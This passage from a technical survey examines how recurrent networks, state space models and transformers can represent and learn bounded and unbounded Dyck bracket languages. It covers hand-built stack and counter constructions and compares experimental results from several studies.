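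In *Depth-bounding is effective* (2018), Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues also let a program infer a grammar from newspaper sentences of up to 20 words, with no limit on depth. A 20-word sentence could in theory reach depth 10, but most of the program's analyses had depth 2. They conclude that the data naturally tend toward limited depth. This is weaker evidence than a count of depths in real sentences, because the program's random starting analyses already clustered around depths 2 and 3.

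Hewitt and colleagues conclude from this literature that centre-embedding rarely goes deeper than 3, and *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* uses Karlsson's result to justify m = 3. The exact number depends on whether the main clause's subject and verb also count as a pair of brackets. If they do, as in the example with the cart, Karlsson's three levels become depth 4. Yao and colleagues add that discourse and narrative can nest more deeply than single sentences, though they expect a fairly small limit there too.

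Sentences can also grow by adding clauses at the end, as in "the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat". A parser like Jin and colleagues' needs hardly any extra memory for these, because no earlier clause is still missing its verb. Writers still avoid long chains of them. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010) finds no grammatical limit, but each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, up to the fourth or fifth level.

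All these figures describe sentences that people produce, so they don't show whether the grammar in a speaker's head has a depth limit. Jin and colleagues derive a bounded grammar from an unbounded one and compare the two to Chomsky's distinction between linguistic competence and performance. For testing networks, the figures support the modest claim that a network can fail on deeply nested brackets and still handle all the depth it needs for ordinary text.

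Another reason to limit the depth is that real networks store each number with a fixed number of bits. A recurrent network then has finitely many states and cannot recognise Dyck-k at every depth, so Hewitt and colleagues regard its failure on the unbounded language as inevitable. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal point out in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) that fixed precision is enough for strings of any length once the depth is limited.

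They tested the idea by training LSTMs on Dyck-2 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. A test string counted as correct only if the network named the right set of possible next symbols at every position. The figures are averages over the five best settings of the network:

| Length of test strings | No depth limit | Depth at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 50 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 52 to 100 | 75.1% | 99.6% |
| 102 to 150 | – | 96.0% |

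Longer random strings tend to nest more deeply. Much of what looked like a difficulty with length was therefore a difficulty with depth.

Precision alone cannot explain that difficulty, however. A state of 150 32-bit numbers holds 4,800 bits, enough by the counting argument to distinguish all stacks of 4,800 brackets of two types. Yet when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings up to depth 15, accuracy declined gradually at greater depths, even though the strings had at most 100 symbols and so could not nest deeper than 50. They suggest that the LSTMs may encode the stack in a way that is unstable or needs too much precision.

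A recurrent network could implement the state table directly, with at least one hidden unit for each state. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that for 100,000 bracket types (the size of a realistic vocabulary) and a depth of 3, this would take about 10²⁰ hidden units, compared with 150 in their own construction.

Learning such a table from examples would be just as impractical. The 10,000 short training strings from Dyck-(30,5) mentioned in the first section have at most 400,000 positions in total, so they can contain less than 2 per cent of the possible stacks. Sharma and colleagues also used 10,000 training strings, but for Dyck-(20,10), which has more than 10 trillion stacks. Their small transformers still achieved 98.2 to 100 per cent accuracy on new strings for closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

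### Can a regular language test for a stack?

A machine can recognise the bounded language without a stack, so passing the test does not show that a network has one. Dyck-(30,5) is a regular language, like the language of the three-state machine in the first section.

Hewitt and colleagues answer that this classification is too coarse, because it puts every language that needs only finite memory into one class. They propose also studying how networks organise their memory. A network that has learned a separate response for each state should fail on states absent from its training data, while one that has learned to process the brackets in a stack one by one should also work on new combinations.

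Their experiment allows this comparison. They trained LSTMs on 20 million symbols from each of several bounded languages and recorded which stacks had occurred. For a depth limit of 5, the coverage was as follows:

| Bracket types | Possible stacks | Share that occurred in training | Share of test stacks that had occurred in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 37,449 | 100% | 100% |
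| 32 | 34.6 million | 15% | 58% |
| 128 | 34.6 billion | 0.03% | 31% |

The test strings were longer than any in training, up to twice the maximum length. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right type of closing bracket more than 80 per cent of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets. The error rate, averaged over the distances between partners, was below 1 in 10,000 for every language. With 128 bracket types, more than two thirds of the different stacks in the test were new to the network, so it must have applied what it learned from some stacks to others rather than memorising a response to each.

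With 2 or 8 bracket types, the same score is much weaker evidence, because every possible stack had occurred in training and the network could have memorized them all. The problem also affects *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which uses Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with depth limits of 4 and 8, as well as without a limit. Its largest bounded language, Dyck-(2,8), has only 511 stacks, so a modest network could have a separate state for each. A perfect score there shows that the network distinguishes the right cases, but not how it stores them. Experimenters could learn more from such a small language by leaving some stacks out of training and testing on those.

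Even when a model cannot use a table, the compact solution need not be a stack. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a two-layer state space model can predict the legal next symbols by storing only the last bracket at each level of nesting, where both brackets of a pair belong to the same level. After `([]`, the last bracket at level 1 is `(` and the last at level 2 is `]`. The deepest level whose last bracket is an opening one is level 1, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. If `{` comes next, it overwrites the `]` at level 2. The model never pushes or pops, but its memory grows in proportion to m log k, as a stack's does.

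Wen, Liu and colleagues (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023) prove that some two-layer transformers can optimally predict bracket strings of bounded depth while spreading their attention evenly over the string, without singling out the top of the stack.

### Counters and other neighbouring languages

Experimenters often test other simple languages alongside Dyck-(k,m), and some of these languages need much less memory. A counter here is a whole number that a machine can raise, lower and compare with zero.

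| Language | Memory that suffices | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | one counter | counting up and down |
| n a's followed by n b's | one counter, plus one bit to record that the b's have begun | counting up once and down once |
| Shuffle-Dyck with k types | k counters | keeping several counts at once |
| Palindromes with a centre mark | a stack | storing a sequence and reversing it |
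| Dyck-(k,m), with k at least 2 | about m log₂ k bits | remembering the types and order of up to m open brackets |

Dyck-1 involves nesting, but it has only one bracket type, so a model needs to track only the number of open brackets. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) points out that this requires no stack. A Dyck-1 string of a million symbols can reach depth 500,000, which a counter can record in 19 bits, whereas a Dyck-2 string of the same length may require 500,000 bits. Fixed precision is therefore hardly an obstacle to counting at any practical length. Hewitt and colleagues cite considerable evidence that LSTMs learn languages that need counters but do not learn Dyck-k.

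Shuffle-Dyck lets brackets of different types cross, so it contains strings such as `([)]` and Hayakawa and Sato's example, `([(]))`. After `([`, either closing bracket may come next in Shuffle-Dyck, but only `]` may in Dyck-2. Success on Shuffle-Dyck therefore does not show that a network stores the order in which brackets of different types opened.

Remembering the order of opening brackets takes more memory than counting how many there are of each type. Ten opening brackets of two types can come in 1,024 different orders, but they produce only 11 different pairs of counts. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, states the general result that the number of memory contents available to a counter machine grows only polynomially with input length, while Dyck-k with two or more bracket types requires exponentially many. A machine with a fixed number of counters therefore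 cannot recognise it.

The language of n a's followed by n b's is context-free and not regular, but a counter is enough to recognise it, so success on it does not show that a network has a stack. Merrill adds the example of n a's, n b's and n c's, which a machine with two counters can recognise and a pushdown automaton cannot. Once the automaton has matched the a's with the b's, it has nothing left to compare with the c's. Counter machines are therefore not simply weaker than pushdown automata, and success on both languages is evidence only of counting.

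Palindromes with a centre mark, such as `abcba`, do require order. Counters would wrongly accept `abcab`, because its two halves contain the same letters even though the second is not the reverse of the first. If each half has m letters from an alphabet of k, the suffix argument applies again and the machine needs at least m log₂ k bits. But all its pushes come before its pops, whereas in Dyck-2 and its bounded versions the two can alternate, as in `([]())`, where the second `(` comes after a pop and while the first is still open. A network could learn to store a sequence and read it backwards without learning to alternate pushes and pops.

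## How a recurrent network can hold a stack

A recurrent network's only memory is a hidden state with a fixed number of entries, but with suitable weights it can store a stack of open brackets there. One method encodes the whole stack in the digits of a single number, and another reserves a group of entries for each level of nesting. Researchers have also attached a separate stack to the network and trained the network to operate it.

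### A stack in one number

Suppose there are two bracket types, and let the digit 1 stand for `(` and the digit 3 for `[`. A stack then becomes a fraction in base 4, with the top bracket as the first digit after the point. An empty stack is 0. To push a bracket, the network divides the number by 4, which moves every digit one place to the right, and adds the new digit in front. To pop, it reverses the calculation:

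```
push (:  x → x/4 + 1/4        pop (:  x → 4x − 1
push [:  x → x/4 + 3/4        pop [:  x → 4x − 3
```

On the prefix `([()]`, which contains three pushes and two pops, the number changes as follows:

| Symbol read | Calculation | x | x in base 4 | Stack, top on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0/4 + 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | `(` |
| `[` | 0.25/4 + 3/4 | 0.8125 | 0.31 | `([` |
| `(` | 0.8125/4 + 1/4 | 0.453125 | 0.131 | `([(` |
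| `)` | 4 × 0.453125 − 1 | 0.8125 | 0.31 | `([` |
| `]` | 4 × 0.8125 − 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | `(` |

The network also has to read the top of the stack. Let σ be the function that turns negative numbers into 0, turns numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves other numbers unchanged. Then σ(4x − 2) is 1 if the top is `[` and 0 otherwise, because x is at least 3/4 in the first case and less than 1/2 in the second. σ(4x) is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other stack. These tests work because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, which leaves gaps between the cases. Ordinary binary digits would leave no such gaps because, as Sarrof and colleagues point out, binary 0.0111…1 and 0.1 can be arbitrarily close even though their first digits differ.

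Bhattamishra and colleagues take this encoding from Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who proved in 1992 that recurrent networks with unlimited precision and time can carry out any computation. Siegelmann and Sontag's network kept computing after reading the whole input, but Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a recurrent network can simulate any deterministic pushdown automaton with only one update per input symbol.

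In one construction, the hidden state contains the automaton's current state and one packed number for each stack symbol. Each update passes through five layers. The first two combine the state, the input symbol and the top of the stack, which determine the automaton's move. The next two prepare three versions of the stack (after a push, after a pop and unchanged) and switch off the two that don't apply. The fifth adds the versions together. Switching off a version needs no multiplication. If c is 1 for the right version and 0 for the others, σ(x + c − 1) equals x when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0, because x always lies between 0 and 1.

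### Where the digits run out

Each level of nesting adds one digit in base 4, which takes two binary digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold a stack of 12 brackets exactly. A 64-bit number, with 53 significant digits, can hold 26, and the common 16-bit format, with 11, can hold 5. On a deeper stack, the computer rounds off the digits at the bottom. The network can still read the top correctly, so it makes no mistake until it has popped down to the lost brackets.

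Each pop also multiplies any existing error by four, so an error of one millionth grows to more than 1 after ten pops. Training rarely produces a weight of exactly 4. With a weight of 4.01 instead, popping all three brackets from the stack `([(` leaves 0.108 rather than 0, which makes the test for an empty stack unreliable. A trained network that relied on this encoding would therefore be fragile, much as Bhattamishra and colleagues suspect LSTMs are.

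Some networks can still count at fixed precision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can count without limit. If its forget and input gates are both 1 and the proposed content is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell's update becomes

$$c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$$

and the cell contains the current depth. A simple RNN can also count if it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A simple RNN with a squashing function cannot, and neither can the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Both keep every entry within a fixed range, so at finite precision they have only finitely many states. LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained on n a's followed by n b's, and on the same language with n c's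 added, did develop such counters.

Whether a network can count depends on what "finite precision" means. Sarrof and colleagues explain that in this work, a number may have any number of digits before the point but only a fixed number after it. A count fits this limit because it grows to the left of the point, but a packed stack does not, because it grows to the right. The stack could instead be stored as a whole number, but the type of the top bracket would then be the remainder after division by 4. Sarrof and colleagues consider reading such a remainder from an unbounded number a formidable problem for typical neural networks.

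Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, likewise concludes that LSTMs work like counter machines. The argument uses an idealisation called a saturated network, in which all the weights are multiplied by a factor that grows without limit. Every gate then becomes exactly 0 or 1. A saturated LSTM can keep or erase an entry of its cell and add or subtract 1, but it can't divide the entry by 4, so it can't hold the packed stack. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) describes the corresponding machine, which can compare a counter with any fixed number, such as 5, not just zero. Like other counter machines, it cannot recognise Dyck-2.

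Even counting has a practical limit, because the LSTM passes its cell through the squashing function tanh before using it for an answer. At 32-bit precision, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes the resulting conflict, in which saturation keeps the gates steady and the count accurate but leaves the output layer little information.

### A slot for each level

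If the stack's depth is at most m, a network can store it without using tiny fractions. Hewitt and colleagues divide the hidden state into m slots, one for each level. In their first construction, each slot has k entries, one for each bracket type. A slot that contains `[` has a 1 in the entry for `[` and 0 in the others.

In the simple RNN, the top of the stack is always in slot 1. A push moves the contents of every slot down by one, and a pop moves them up by one. A fixed matrix can perform either shift, but the simple RNN has only one matrix, W, for all symbols. Hewitt and colleagues therefore double the space to 2mk entries. At each step, W puts the result of a push in one half and the result of a pop in the other. The input symbol then adds a large negative number to the half for the operation that did not occur, and the squashing function turns that half into zeros. Since one half is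 always empty, the next step can read both and recover the correct stack.

At finite precision the squashing function reaches 0 and 1, which in theory it only approaches. Each update therefore restores the entries to exact values, a correction the packed number lacks, so a bracket can stay in memory for any number of steps.

An LSTM needs only mk entries, because its gates can choose where to write. The bottom of the stack is now in slot 1. The cell stores the whole stack, while the hidden state contains only the top slot, which tells the gates where to act next. For an opening bracket, the proposed content is that bracket in every slot, but the input gate opens only the first free one. For a closing bracket, the forget gate clears the top slot and keeps those below it. With a depth limit of 3, the prefix `([]{` gives:

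| Symbol read | Gate action | Cell, slots 1 to 3 | Hidden state, slots 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | write to slot 1 | `(` – – | `(` – – |
| `[` | write to slot 2 | `(` `[` – | – `[` – |
| `]` | clear slot 2 | `(` – – | `(` – – |
| `{` | write to slot 2 | `(` `{` – | – `{` – |

The output layer can find the legal next symbols from these slots, which show whether the stack is empty or full and which bracket is on top. Hewitt and colleagues count a network as generating the language if there is a fixed threshold such that, at every step, the network gives every legal symbol at least that probability and every illegal symbol less.

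The slots can be smaller still. Binary codes can represent four bracket types with two entries: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Hewitt and colleagues store each code together with its opposite, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. To test for a type, the output layer adds up the entries in which that type's code has a 1. For 0110 the total is 2 if the slot contains 0110 and at most 1 if it contains any other code, so a threshold of 1.5 identifies it. With a few further entries per slot, the totals are

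$$3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m \ \text{ for the LSTM,} \qquad 6m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 2m \ \text{ for the simple RNN,}$$

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first column of figures below gives the number of different stacks, which is also the number of units in a network that has one unit for each stack.

| Language | One unit per stack | Simple RNN with slots | LSTM with slots | Bits needed to tell all stacks apart |
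|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,3) | 15 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Dyck-(30,5) | 25,137,931 | 140 | 70 | 25 |
| Dyck-(128,5) | 34.6 billion | 200 | 100 | 36 |

The best general method known to Hewitt and colleagues for building a finite-state machine into a network uses a number of units proportional to $k^{m/2}$, roughly the square root of the number of states. For Dyck-(30,5), this is on the order of 5,000 units. Some regular languages with the same number of states require a network of this size if its units can only be on or off. Bracket languages need far fewer units because a network can store each nesting level separately.

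By the counting argument in the previous section, the number of entries in any fixed-precision design must grow at least in proportion to m log k, so the LSTM construction is optimal up to a constant factor. That factor can be large. Two 32-bit numbers have enough bits for all the stacks of Dyck-(128,5), while the construction uses 100 entries. It needs the extra entries because it stores only zeros and ones, which are much easier to keep accurate than a long row of digits.

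Hewitt and colleagues also used this formula to choose the size of the LSTMs in their experiments, from 6 units for Dyck-(2,3) to 100 for Dyck-(128,5). Training succeeded at every size, so a network needs little spare capacity to learn these languages. The high accuracy does not show that the trained LSTMs arranged their memory in slots.

### The same memory without a stack

In the LSTM construction, the gates use the previous hidden state to find the top of the stack. A state space model can't do this within one layer, because its gates depend only on the current input. Sarrof and colleagues' design, which stores only the last bracket at each level, therefore needs two layers. The first layer finds the depth by counting. In the notation of the first section, A is always 1 and B is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one.

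The first layer passes on both the symbol and the depth, so the second layer's gates can depend on the level of the current bracket. The second layer has about log₂ k entries for each level. When a bracket arrives, the second layer sets A to 0 and B to the bracket's binary code in the entries for that bracket's level, which replaces the old content. At all other levels, it sets A to 1 and B to 0, which leaves the content unchanged.

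The total grows in proportion to m log k, as in the LSTM construction. Sarrof and colleagues also prove, more generally, that state space models with nonnegative gates, such as Mamba, can predict the legal next symbols of a regular language if and only if that language is star-free. The bounded bracket languages are star-free, but the theorem's general method would probably need a much larger network than the two-layer design.

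Sarrof and colleagues then trained Mamba on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols. With two layers, it was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols. It did much worse on Dyck-1, which has only one bracket type but no depth limit. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, a one-layer Mamba predicted every position correctly in all test strings of that length, but in only 62.6 per cent of those with 51 to 100 symbols and 13.9 per cent of those with 101 to 150. Longer Dyck-1 strings can have more brackets open at once than any training string did, whereas Dyck-(8,10) never allows more than 10. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that such unbounded counts explain the weaker results on languages that require counting.

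### Attaching a stack from outside

An external stack avoids the limit on depth because it can add an entry for every item. Das, Giles and Sun built the first recurrent network with such a stack in 1992, according to Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*. Such a network is difficult to train if it must either push or pop. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each based on how the output would respond, but a small change usually does not affect whether the network pushes or pops, and so does not show which way to adjust the weights.

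In 2015, Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov solved this problem by letting the network perform all the actions at once, each with a weight. In the version that DuSell and Chiang (2023), in *Stack Attention*, describe, the weights for pushing, doing nothing and popping add up to 1, and the item at position i, counted from the top, becomes

$$V_t[i] = a^{\text{push}} V_{t-1}[i-1] + a^{\text{none}} V_{t-1}[i] + a^{\text{pop}} V_{t-1}[i+1]$$

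where $V_{t-1}[0]$ stands for the new item. Suppose the stack contains 0.8 above 0.3, and the network pushes 0.5 with weight 0.9 and pops with weight 0.1. A full push would give 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and a full pop would give just 0.3. The mixture is 0.48, 0.72, 0.27. The result now changes smoothly with the action weights, so ordinary training can adjust them.

Splitting the weight between pushing and popping makes the stack's contents less exact. If the network gives the right action a weight of 0.9 at each of twenty steps, only 12 per cent of the total weight belongs to the intended sequence of actions. For the stack to work on long strings, the network must learn to put almost all the weight on one action at each step. In 2015, Edward Grefenstette and colleagues attached stacks, queues and double-linked lists to LSTMs. Their networks with stacks and queues did better than plain LSTMs at converting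 one string into another.

Suzgun and colleagues tested several attached memories on Dyck-2. Their networks had just eight hidden units, and each item on the stack was a single number. The training set contained 5,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and the test set 5,000 strings of 52 to 100. As in Bhattamishra and colleagues' tests, a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. They trained each network ten times, with these results on the test strings:

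| Network | Worst run | Median run | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0.28% | 1.02% | 4.10% | 1.39% |
| RNN with Joulin and Mikolov's stack | 0% | 100% | 100% | 70.00% |
| RNN with Suzgun and colleagues' stack | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| LSTM with a stack | 2.78% | 98.25% | 100% | 87.51% |
| RNN with a fixed-size memory | 0% | 99.91% | 100% | 68.73% |

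The stack clearly helped, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The plain LSTM had not mastered even the short training strings, on which its median accuracy was only 53 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues made three passes through the training set. Bhattamishra and colleagues later trained plain LSTMs for up to 100 passes, tried many settings, and reached 75 per cent accuracy on strings of 52 to 100 symbols.

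A plot of one network with the fixed-size memory suggests that it stored a value at each opening bracket and removed one at each closing bracket, and that it kept a special value of about 0.45 at the bottom of the stack. This value allowed it to recognise an empty stack.

More bracket types made training less reliable. On Dyck-3, the best design was perfect in eight of ten runs, while the LSTMs with a stack averaged about 50 per cent. On Dyck-6, no network exceeded 60.38 per cent until Suzgun and colleagues enlarged the hidden state to 12 units and each stack item to five numbers. Their RNN with a stack then averaged 99.85 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for the plain LSTM.

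A delay in the design may have contributed to this difficulty. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, point out that a recurrent network of this kind changes the stack at one step but can't read the result until the next. After `([]`, it should predict `)`, but the top item it has just read is still the one for `[`. The network can work around this by storing each bracket with the type of the bracket beneath it. Dyck-2 then needs six values, including those for brackets at the bottom of the stack, and Dyck-6 needs 42, which are hard to distinguish in a single blurred number.

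Palindromes with a centre mark were also hard to learn. When both halves used the same letters, only three of 90 runs with attached memory succeeded. When each stack item held five numbers, the networks learned the task almost perfectly. The attached stack gives the network somewhere to store the symbols, but the network still has to learn how to encode them and when to push and pop. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which stack networks were harder to train than ordinary LSTMs and did slightly worse.

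### Stacks that keep several guesses open

Joulin and Mikolov's stack can follow many sequences of pushes and pops at once, but at each step it applies the same action weights to all of them. This is a problem for even-length palindromes such as `abba`, because the same weights can't pop for a guess that the middle has been reached and push for a guess that it comes later.

DuSell and Chiang's nondeterministic stack simulates a pushdown automaton that can make such guesses. The network gives each possible move a weight, which may depend on the automaton's state and the symbol on top of its stack. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its moves. The network then receives the average of the top stack items across all runs, weighted by the weight of each run. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the string, but an algorithm that reuses the parts they have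 in common can calculate the average in cubic time. With this stack, a network can recognise every context-free language.

DuSell and Chiang's stack attention uses the same nondeterministic stack in a transformer, where it replaces the ordinary attention in one layer. They tested it on five context-free languages, with training strings of 40 to 80 symbols and test strings of up to 100, and measured how far each network's predicted probabilities were from the true ones. The transformer with the nondeterministic stack did better than both the plain transformer and the one with Joulin and Mikolov's stack on all three languages that require guessing. One of these was a language Sheila Greibach designed in 1973 to be as hard to parse as any context-free language.

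The transformer with the nondeterministic stack did poorly on strings longer than those in training when tested on Dyck-2 and on palindromes with a centre mark, neither of which requires guessing. An external stack removes the limit on how much the network can store, but it does not ensure that the network generalises to longer strings.

The simulation is also slow. DuSell and Chiang trained three transformers of similar size on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The results below include perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

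| Transformer | Perplexity | Training examples per second | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention only | 92.84 | 859 | 394 MB |
| With Joulin and Mikolov's stack | 98.67 | 345 | 397 MB |
| With the nondeterministic stack | 88.54 | 27 | 1.91 GB |

The nondeterministic stack gave the best predictions, but training was about 32 times slower. In a small German–English translation test, it scored below the plain transformer at all three model sizes. DuSell and Chiang suggest this may be because the sentences, which had at most 150 characters, contain little deep nesting, because ordinary transformers already learn enough syntax, or because training fails to find weights that use the stack well.

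DuSell and Cotterell asked whether a stack also makes a network more likely to choose a rule based on nesting when its training examples fit a simpler rule equally well. One task was to turn statements into questions. In training, the verb that had to move to the front was always both the main verb and the first verb. For "my raven that doesn't sleep does change", moving the main verb gives "does my raven that doesn't sleep change?", but moving the first verb gives "doesn't my raven that sleep does change?".

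The transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer produced the whole correct question an average of 32 per cent of the time over five runs. Networks without special help had typically scored 0 per cent in earlier studies. But when the networks had to change verbs from the past to the present tense, even this transformer tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun rather than with its subject.

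No simple RNN or LSTM, with or without a stack, mastered even the test sentences that resembled the training data. DuSell and Cotterell attribute this to the fixed size of the hidden state, which makes it hard to copy a sentence. A stack is poorly suited to copying because it returns the words in reverse order.

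## How transformers match brackets, and where they cannot

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has access to every earlier bracket, but it must match each closing bracket to its opening bracket in a fixed number of layers. Researchers have found several ways to set the weights by hand so that a transformer can do this, and have proved that some kinds of transformer cannot. Some of these results seem to conflict, usually because they make different assumptions about attention, numerical precision or positional encoding. All of these results concern expressivity, meaning what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting.

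### Removing pairs layer by layer

One method relies on hard attention, an idealisation in which a head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted average of all positions. In Yao and colleagues' construction, each layer matches opening brackets with closing brackets directly to their right, ignoring any that earlier layers have matched, so matching proceeds from the innermost pairs outward. If brackets nest at most m deep, this takes m layers, and one more layer checks that no bracket is left over.

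Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformers, work through the version for depth 2 on the string `(())(()())`. A dot marks a bracket that the network has matched:

```
position        1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
input           (  (  )  )  (  (  )  (  )  )
after layer 1   (  .  .  )  (  .  .  .  .  )
after layer 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
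```

In `(())(()())`, layer 1 matches positions 2 and 3, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. That leaves `()()`, which layer 2 matches completely, so the final layer accepts. On `((()))`, the outermost pair would remain after two layers, so the network would reject the string. This is how it enforces the depth limit.

To find the nearest unmatched bracket on its left, a position compares the scores

$$\frac{j}{n} - m_j$$

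for all earlier positions j, where n is the length of the string and $m_j$ is 1 if the bracket at j already has a partner and 0 if not. In layer 2, position 10 sees a score of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at position 9 and still lower scores at positions 6 to 8. Position 5 scores 0.5 and position 4 scores 0.4, so the head reads position 5. Another head does the same to the right, for opening brackets. The feed-forward network then compares the two brackets. If one opens, the other closes and their types agree, it marks them as matched. If the types differ, it records an error, as it would in layer 1 for the middle two brackets of `([)]`. If both open or both close, it leaves them for a later layer.

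Adding bracket types enlarges the network only slightly, because each position needs only about log₂ k entries to store which of the k types it holds. Increasing the nesting depth enlarges it more, because each level needs another layer. The method also requires heads that attend to later positions, so it suits a network that classifies complete strings better than one that predicts the next symbol.

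### Finding the depth, then the stack top

Yao and colleagues' other construction has just two layers, regardless of the depth limit, and each position uses no later tokens. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second uses these depths to find the top of the stack.

In the first layer, a head spreads its attention evenly over the string so far and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i this gives the depth divided by i. For `([]{})`, the two layers produce the following:

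| Position | Symbol | Depth | Average in layer 1 | What layer 2 finds | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1 | `[` at 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 1/3 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 1/2 | `{` at 4 | `}` |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | 1/5 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | 0 | start token | none |

The averages are not yet usable as depths. Positions 1 and 2 have the same average but different depths, while positions 1, 3 and 5 have the same depth but different averages. The network removes the division by i with layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed size. It turns the depth d into a direction in the plane with the angle

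$$\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{m+2-d}$$

This is the direction of the pair (m + 2 − d, d), which does not change when both numbers are divided by i. With a depth limit of 3, depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 become angles of 0, 14, 34 and 56 degrees.

In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

$$20m^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are unit vectors for the two directions, and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The dot product of the directions is 1 if the depths agree and less than 1 − 1/(10m²) if they don't, so a wrong depth lowers the score by at least 2. An opening bracket adds 2 to the score, and the term j/n, which is at most 1, gives later positions a higher score. The highest-scoring position is therefore the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

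The most recent opening bracket at the current depth is always the top of the stack. The top bracket raised the depth to its current value, and the depth has not fallen below that value since, or the bracket would have been closed. A later opening bracket could only have reached the same depth after such a fall. At depth 0, the head attends to the start token, and the network predicts that the string may end.

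This design needs only about log₂ k entries per position, while a recurrent network's state must grow in proportion to m log k. However, the transformer also stores the vectors of all n positions, and its computation grows as n². Its numbers also need about log n bits each to distinguish the positions. The transformer can handle Dyck-k without a depth limit if it receives more position information, including n, but Yao and colleagues doubt that training would produce this version.

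### Working without a positional encoding

Hayakawa and Sato build transformers for unbounded Dyck-k without positional encoding. Instead, the first layer converts the start token's shrinking share of attention into a direction that identifies the position. Two more layers are enough to predict the next symbol. One computes the depth, and the other finds the closing bracket that is allowed.

Recognising whole strings takes five layers. The first layer finds the positions, and the next two compute the depth and the depth plus one. The network needs both because the depth after a closing bracket is one less than the depth after its partner. In `()`, the depth is 1 after the opening bracket and 0 after the closing one. The fourth layer compares the type of each closing bracket with that of the nearest opening bracket at the right depth. The fifth layer checks that every comparison succeeded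 and that the final depth is 0.

The start token matters because without it or a positional encoding, a transformer that reads `((((` averages identical vectors at every position and so computes the same result at each one, regardless of how many brackets it has read. Hayakawa and Sato also give a nine-layer version without a start token, but it only works on strings whose first two symbols differ. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a transformer with a causal mask and no positional encoding can recognise Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. The five-layer network shows that this limit does not apply to every transformer without a positional encoding.

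Hayakawa and Sato assume numbers with unlimited precision, and some steps involve very large values. They leave open whether the network would still work with the 16-bit or smaller numbers that large models often use.

### A counting program for Dyck-1

With one bracket type, the network only has to count. Researchers often write such solutions in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers at every position. It can pass information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have a certain property. In a transformer, a head that spreads its attention evenly does this counting.

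*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) introduces the language with a program for Dyck-1. In words, it has these rules:

```
opens       = number of ( so far
closes      = number of ) so far
violation   = closes is greater than opens
accept      = opens equals closes, and there have been no violations so far
```

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) uses the string `())()(` as an example of an incorrect input. It has three brackets of each kind, so the totals alone would not expose it:

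| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At the end the counts agree, but there have been two violations, so the program rejects.

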